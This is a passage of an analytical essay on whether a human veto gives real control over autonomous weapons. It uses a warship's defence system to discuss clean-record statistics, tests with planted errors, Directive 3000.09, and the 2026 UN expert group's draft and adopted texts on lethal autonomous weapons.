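If 1 per cent of the system's attacks are wrong and an attentive officer catches 90 per cent of those, the chance that the officer vetoes any given attack is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009, and the chance of no veto is 0.991. The chance of no vetoes in 200 attacks is therefore 0.991<sup>200</sup>, about 16 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of attacks are wrong, it is 0.9991<sup>200</sup>, about 84 per cent. An officer who approves every attack would also have a record of no vetoes, whatever the error rate.

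| Share of attacks that are wrong | Chance of a clean record if the officer catches 90% of errors | Chance of a clean record if the officer never vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 100% |

A captain might start out thinking the officer is equally likely to be attentive or to have stopped looking. With the less reliable weapon, the clean record should raise the captain's estimate that the officer has stopped looking from 50 to about 86 per cent. With the more reliable one, the estimate should rise only to about 54 per cent. So as the weapon gets better, its log becomes nearly useless for judging its supervisor.

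The calculation assumes that the engagements are independent, but errors often come in clusters because one fault affects many attacks. Suppose a software fault occurs in one deployment out of ten and makes 10 per cent of that deployment's attacks wrong, while the other nine have no errors. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but an attentive officer now has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, rather than 16 per cent.

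It also assumes that the officer never vetoes a correct attack, but real people sometimes do. If an attentive officer wrongly vetoes one correct attack in 100, the chance of no vetoes with the more reliable weapon drops from 84 to about 11 per cent. No vetoes at all would then be a reason for the captain to worry.

Reviewing the targets afterwards gives better evidence, but only if some of them were wrong. If reviewers found that two of the 200 were civilian aircraft, an officer who catches 90 per cent of errors would have had a 1 per cent chance of missing both, provided the same fault did not hide both. If all 200 were hostile, the officer had no errors to catch, so the officer's silence would be consistent with any level of attention.

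### Feeling in control

The captain could instead ask the officer, who might sincerely report feeling in control of what happened. Psychologists call this feeling of making things happen the *sense of agency*. But the officer on the sister ship, whose veto button had a broken wire, would have had no reason to answer differently. That officer never pressed the button, so the broken wire changed nothing in the officer's experience.

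People also tend to feel in control when events turn out as they wish, and a reliable weapon gives its supervisor that experience every day, whatever the supervisor does. The feeling would be good evidence of the ability to intervene only if it weakened whenever that ability did, and several of the failures described above remove the ability without the supervisor noticing. An officer who has come to trust the display too much will probably feel *more* confident. Conversely, a supervisor who feels like a bystander may still notice an airliner at once and stop the attack.

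### Testing with planted errors

A better test is to create mistakes on purpose and see whether the supervisor stops them. The cancelled targets in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment worked this way, since the researchers knew which attacks an operator should prevent. On the warship, the software could occasionally mark a simulated airliner as hostile even though its details were on the flight list. The launcher would be blocked so that it could not fire. If the officer did not know which marks were simulated, the test would avoid the main weakness of an announced drill.

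A few tests can expose a bad supervisor. An officer who catches half of all errors has about a 3 per cent chance of catching five planted ones in a row, and one who is reading a book will probably miss the first. Showing that a supervisor is very good takes more tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an officer catches at least 90 per cent of planted errors, the captain would need to see the officer catch 29 in a row, which means planting slightly more than one a week during the deployment.

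The testing would also change the behavior it measures. With 29 planted errors and two real ones in six months, the officer would meet an error about every six days and so have a reason to keep checking. That would help while the tests continued, but the result would not apply to a ship that had stopped running them or had never started.

Planting errors during combat creates risks. A simulated airliner could occupy the officer just as a real one appeared, and an officer who has seen the system make many apparent mistakes might start to veto shots at real missiles. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that people distrust even a highly reliable system after they have seen it fail. A navy would therefore also need to plant correct identifications that look doubtful, and count how often the officer wrongly rejected them. The tests are also limited to errors that somebody has thought of. An officer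 who catches every simulated airliner may still miss a ghost track like those linked to the F/A-18 shoot-down.

### When a human veto makes things worse

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic doubts that keeping a person in this position is always desirable. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022), she argues that some systems work less well with a person involved, such as ship defences that have to react faster than people can, or groups of drones that share more information than anyone can follow. Whether this is true of a particular system is a question of fact. If it is, she says, it will be very hard to justify keeping the person there for safety, the usual reason for wanting one.

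The warship example shows how this could happen. Suppose again that the officer catches 90 per cent of errors but wrongly vetoes one correct attack in 100. If 1 per cent of the system's 200 attacks are wrong, the officer will on average prevent 1.8 wrongful attacks and let about two real missiles or drones through. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, the officer will still let about two through but will prevent only 0.18 wrongful attacks. An airliner may carry more people than a missile would kill, so these totals alone do not show which ship is safer. But as the weapon improves, the veto prevents fewer wrongful attacks, while mistaken vetoes let through almost as many missiles and drones as before.

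The best reply is that Davidovic may be right about safety, but that this does not settle whether the supervisor has control. A poor driver who takes over from a good automatic one makes the journey more dangerous but still controls the car. Someone who wants a human veto for safety's sake can make a narrower reply, that the veto should be restricted rather than removed. If standing orders allow the officer to cancel a shot only when the target matches a civilian flight, the officer will wrongly cancel far fewer shots.

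Davidovic's argument also depends on how well testers can measure performance. Tests can show that a weapon performs better without a supervisor in the situations the testers included. A person might be most useful in situations they left out, though she could fairly reply that this is only a hope until someone shows that supervisors do better there.

Davidovic also objects that oversight can be an illusion even when operators have plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. When weapon and operators perform badly together, the developers often change the display or the training until the operators accept the machine's correct answers. She imagines testers who keep rejecting a legitimate target because an object beside it looks like a school bus but isn't one. When the developers remove the misleading information, the testers start to agree with the system and accuracy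 rises. The operators still make every decision, but the developers have arranged the display so that the operators will agree with the machine. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, had already warned interface designers, especially those working on military systems, that decision support systems are vulnerable to ethical pitfalls over automation and accountability.

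Davidovic's example is troubling because on another day the object could be a real school bus, and the operators would no longer be able to see it. But designers can also raise accuracy by giving operators more information, such as the indicator of climb or descent that the Vincennes lacked. Both kinds of change can make operators agree with a correct machine more often, so a higher rate of agreement does not show which kind the developers have made, but tests with planted errors can. After a good change to the display, operators will accept more of the machine's correct classifications and still reject the wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the developers have weakened the veto.

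## The United States directive and the draft international text on autonomous weapons

Government rules determine whether the warship's defensive system counts as an autonomous weapon and, if it does, what its navy must do. The United States has had such rules since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. In September 2026, a United Nations expert group adopted a text that may become the basis of an international agreement.

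### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes "operator-supervised" systems, which an operator can override but which need no further input. The warship's system therefore counts as autonomous, however often the officer uses the veto. So does the Harpy, which nobody can call off.

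Designers of a supervised system must give operators a way to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Operators need not be able to stop every mistake. Suppose a fault makes the system fire at a different friendly aircraft every four seconds, and the officer needs ten seconds to notice and shut it down. By then the system will have fired three missiles. The officer may still save the remaining aircraft, and the directive does not specify how many losses would be unacceptable.

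The power to override matters more when the Pentagon decides who has to approve a weapon. Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts supervised systems from this review if they attack objects rather than people and defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against very fast or very numerous attacks. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other standards, including those for testing and training.

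If engineers removed the veto button from the warship's system, the system would lose this exemption, even if it went on to attack the same 200 targets. The directive therefore gives some weight to a power that nobody uses. This makes sense for a review held before anyone has used the weapon, when every veto is still unused. But the exemption depends on the system's design and purpose, so the system keeps it even if the officer never looks at the display or a wire later breaks.

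### Judgment instead of control

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States prefers this standard to meaningful human control and explained why in a working paper for the UN expert group in August 2018. It argued that an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but still exercise little or no judgment if he only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended.

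The same reasoning applies to a supervisor with a veto. An officer who lets every attack go ahead without looking exercises no more judgment than one who approves every attack without looking. The United States would reply that a commander may have exercised judgment earlier, by deciding where to activate the weapon and against what, and that automation can help carry out that decision more accurately. This is close to Wood's view that people can control a weapon through the limits they set before launch.

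The directive seems less likely to rule out the inattentive officer. It requires a design that *allows* people to exercise judgment, and a working display, a veto button and eight seconds' warning may satisfy that requirement whether or not the officer looks up from a book. The directive also requires training, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Better feedback might have helped the Patriot tactical director in 2003, who apparently did not realise that the batteries were in automatic mode, but it would not help someone who had stopped reading the display.

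### What the UN expert group agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument". The group adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them a week later in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UN's transcripts of these meetings are unofficial and machine-generated, so small differences in wording may be transcription errors.

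Much of the 18 December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), remained in the final report. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report as "significantly watered down" and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
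| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator" | Defined by what a system "is capable of", not by its purpose or main function, according to the chair |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", in the chair's words |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular the law of war | Only the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch |
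| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States should ensure that its capabilities, limits and effects "are understood" | Its use and effects "can be understood", according to the chair |

The change in the last row resembles the difference between the two officers with no vetoes. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that people actually understood the weapon. On 3 September, in the session transcribed as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording required only that understanding be possible. A navy could meet that standard by giving the officer a good manual, even if the officer never read it.

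The change in word order may also matter. In "human judgement and control", the word "human" naturally applies to both nouns. In "control and human judgment", it applies only to judgment, so a state could argue that a machine may supply the control, for instance by automatically blocking attacks in an air corridor. Three days before the text was adopted, Human Rights Watch, in its statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked states to attach "human" to both words. It still summarised the adopted text as requiring human control and judgment, so it does not seem to have read the new order as allowing machine control.

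States also removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability that a draft had included that summer. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms in the law of war. That objection is reasonable for a legal text, but a supervisor who cannot predict how a weapon goes wrong will have trouble deciding when to stop it. The loss of references to design matters for the same reason. The Vincennes crew had no indicator of climb or descent because of a decision that engineers and naval reviewers had made years earlier.

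### "Without intervention by a human operator"

The phrase in the December draft could mean that nobody intervenes, that nobody *can* intervene, or that nobody *needs* to. The draft covers the warship's system under some of these readings but not others.

If the phrase means that nobody intervenes, the text covers the warship's system because the officer let all 200 engagements go ahead. But under that reading, nobody could classify a weapon before its first attack, even though the same draft calls for states to carry out legal reviews before deployment.

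If it means that nobody can intervene, the text does not cover the warship's system. A manufacturer could take almost any weapon outside the rules by adding a veto button, even one that allowed only two seconds to press it. The sister ship's system would fall inside the rules because of its broken wire, though nobody on board would know. This reading also fits badly with another part of the draft, under which states should ensure that these weapons can be deactivated in time or will shut themselves down. It is strained to define the weapons as ones that nobody can stop and then expect states to make sure that someone can, though the self-shutdown option prevents an outright contradiction.

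The draft is best read as meaning that nobody needs to intervene for the weapon to engage a target. This reading gives full effect to the word "can" in the draft and matches the American definition. The understanding that the chair put on record shortly before the text was adopted, in a session with a United Nations transcript, also supports it. He said that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement, and that the group had considered defining the weapons by their purpose or primary function and decided against it. On this reading, the text covers the warship's system whether its officer is attentive, inattentive or unable to press the button.

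The text excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. In the debate of 1 September, transcribed in another part of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway gave the examples of an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group. The chair later confirmed that the exclusion does not apply when people determine only a *category* of targets and the system chooses from it.

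The satisfied officer does not seem to have determined target 117, because the system chose it from a category of hostile objects and the officer only declined to veto the attack. A navy might argue that checking the target before declining was enough. An operator who must approve each attack has a better claim to have determined the target, even if he approves by reflex. The exclusion may therefore favour a person who approves 200 attacks without thinking over one who studies 200 attacks and finds no reason to stop any. It is a sensible way to sort weapons, but it would be a poor test of how well anyone was controlling them.

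### A target chosen at noon

States also disagreed about whether people must determine anything besides the target. The chair had proposed adding "the moment of engagement". Israel objected that the critical judgment is complete once a person has determined the target. Norway, following Brazil, wanted the person to have determined the circumstances of the engagement as well.

Suppose a commander picks out one rocket launcher at noon and sends a drone that attacks it at four o'clock. On Israel's view, the commander has made the judgment that matters. But if the street was empty at noon and is full of children by four, the commander has judged the launcher without judging the attack that takes place. Norway's wording covers this case, but Singapore pointed out that nobody can fully determine circumstances such as the weather or what an enemy will do. Singapore proposed that people take into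 account the *anticipated* circumstances instead.

China raised a different problem, which was that armed forces have used weapons set off by their targets since the First World War, and nobody can know beforehand exactly when these weapons will attack. If the text exempted only weapons whose moment of attack people determine, it would cover many that China does not consider autonomous. This dispute was about which weapons to regulate, so it did not settle whether someone must be able to call off an attack when circumstances change.

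### Weapons that switch themselves off

One of the December draft's five measures on human judgment and control covers the power to stop a weapon. Under it, states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain a mechanism that makes them destroy, switch off or neutralise themselves. The words "and/or" allow a state to follow this measure without giving anyone the power to intervene.

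A drone that nobody can contact after launch, and that destroys itself after an hour if it has found no target, would satisfy the measure, yet during that hour nobody could stop it from attacking a school bus. The timer still protects people, since the drone cannot attack anyone the following day, and the CCW already has similar rules for some mines that armed forces scatter from a distance. But like the soldiers who clear a street before a strike, the timer reduces the danger without giving a supervisor any control over a particular attack.

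Even being able to deactivate a weapon may fall short of a veto. The draft does not specify who must be able to do so, or how soon is "timely". If shutting down the warship's system takes a minute, the officer cannot stop a mistaken shot that the display marked eight seconds before launch, though they can prevent later mistakes. Shutting down the system also leaves the ship without its automatic defence, whereas a veto cancels a single shot, so an officer who has only the first option has a strong reason to hesitate when real missiles may be on the way.

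Human Rights Watch listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the components of human control in the draft under discussion on 1 September. Its later account of what states had removed did not include that ability. Even in December, none of the five measures was a strict duty, because the draft said only that states "should" take them.

Most of the draft's other measures apply before an attack. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a human should assess the legal obligations. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. A commander could take all these measures at noon and then leave the drone alone. They fit Wood's account of control much better than they fit an account that depends on a supervisor at a screen, although the draft also includes training, understandable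 displays and steps against automation bias.

Before the text was adopted, Türkiye stated that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and that they create no standard beyond the existing law of war. Other states did not have to share this understanding. The officer on the warship does not directly control the missile, so a state could accept Türkiye's statement and still insist that an officer be able to stop an attack.

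### The duty to cancel an attack

Existing law addresses stopping an attack more directly than the UN text does. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. The same duty applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

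An officer who recognises an airliner at target 117 and has time to press the button must therefore press it. The officer's power to intervene matters legally at that moment, even if the officer has never used it. If no such target appears, the officer can complete the deployment without vetoing anything and still comply with the rule.

The words "becomes apparent" cause difficulty when a supervisor is not looking, because nothing becomes apparent to an officer who is reading a book. It would be perverse if an officer could avoid the duty to cancel an attack by not looking, and other parts of Article 57 help to prevent this. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, and those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. If the officer's checks are part of how the navy verifies targets, giving up those checks may breach these duties even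 though the duty to cancel never arose.

The article does not seem to prohibit weapons that nobody can stop, although one could argue that a duty to cancel an attack is empty unless someone has the power to cancel it. Armies have long fired artillery shells lawfully, and nobody can recall a shell. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regards a similar duty as binding on all states by custom. Its version requires parties to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack, and there is nothing feasible to do once a shell is in the air.

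As with Wood's grenade, the comparison is less convincing for a drone that searches for six hours. Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. If a commander could use a drone with or without a working communications link, and both would do the job equally well, the possibility of children arriving is a reason to choose the one with the link. The power to intervene therefore has some legal weight even before anyone needs it, but this argument depends on what is feasible and does not require every weapon to have a veto. The Protocol does not bind the United States or Türkiye, which have not joined it, and Türkiye said that it accepted the UN text's "must" provisions only as far as its own obligations went.

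### When supervision with an override is enough

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a more definite rule. They distinguish several levels of human involvement, from a person who selects the target and starts the attack to a person who only activates the weapon. They think people should choose the targets by default. They accept supervision with a power to override only for defensive systems that attack objects, such as weapons that intercept incoming missiles and rockets. Requiring a person to approve every shot from these systems could leave people undefended.

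Under this rule, a veto is enough for the warship, which defends merchant ships against missiles and drones. But when the drone searches a town for a rocket launcher, a person would have to choose or approve the attack, even if the launcher is a lawful target and a supervisor with a veto is watching closely.

The rule resembles the exemption in the American directive but serves a different purpose. The Pentagon uses the category to decide which weapons can skip a senior review, and it may approve weapons outside the category after that review. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the category to decide when a veto is enough human control.

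They want human control so that there is a safeguard when the weapon fails, someone to hold responsible, and a moral agent making the decisions that affect people's lives. An officer who never looks at the display can hardly provide the safeguard or make a decision about a target. So under the rule, a veto *may* be enough, provided that the supervisor can use it effectively.

The Patriot shoot-downs show a weakness in the category, because a system intended only to attack missiles still kills people when it mistakes an aircraft for a missile. The case for accepting only a veto also depends on how fast and numerous the attacks are, and missiles were rare in Iraq. A government applying the rule would do better to ask whether approving each shot is impractical in the present conflict than to exempt a type of weapon permanently.

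### The ICRC, campaigners and opposing states

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has recommended that the restrictions include effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* urged states to keep the draft's detailed measures on human judgment and control, and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk.

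The ICRC also asked states to restore a limit from an earlier draft, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. With this limit, a supervisor would not have to notice that change, because the weapon could not attack buses. The limit would not protect an airliner that the radar had classified as a missile, however, so the officer would still have to catch that mistake.

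In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), the international campaign Stop Killer Robots put more weight on control itself, arguing that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. As a general claim this goes too far, because blame does not always require control, as with the officer who left the console. It is more plausible as a claim about responsibility for the attack itself, because punishing that officer would not mean anyone had made a responsible decision about the target.

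Russia told the September meeting that human control is an important way to ensure compliance with the law of war, but that states should choose its forms and methods. It saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Its position on methods has some merit, because a rule requiring approval for every shot might suit the drone over the town but leave the warship defenceless. However, a state free to choose any form of control could choose a supervisor who never looks at the screen. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national approaches could undermine international law.

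On 3 September the United States praised the draft's overall approach but said that the text had to state existing law accurately, especially since states belong to different treaties. The text was later changed, and the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The accusation and the American explanation could both be true, since a change that makes a text more accurate about existing law can also make it less demanding.

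### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty based on the text, including 70 parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, but the CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. In October, according to the ICRC, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

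The Review Conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, after negotiations through the night. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding commitments, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. Anews reports that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol to the Convention.

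Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on one. Stop Killer Robots warned that the delay puts civilians at risk, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Until states agree on further rules, the existing law of war governs the warship and the drone. Over the next two years, the expert group could require that a person be able to stop each attack wherever feasible, or it could keep the "and/or" wording that allows a timer instead.
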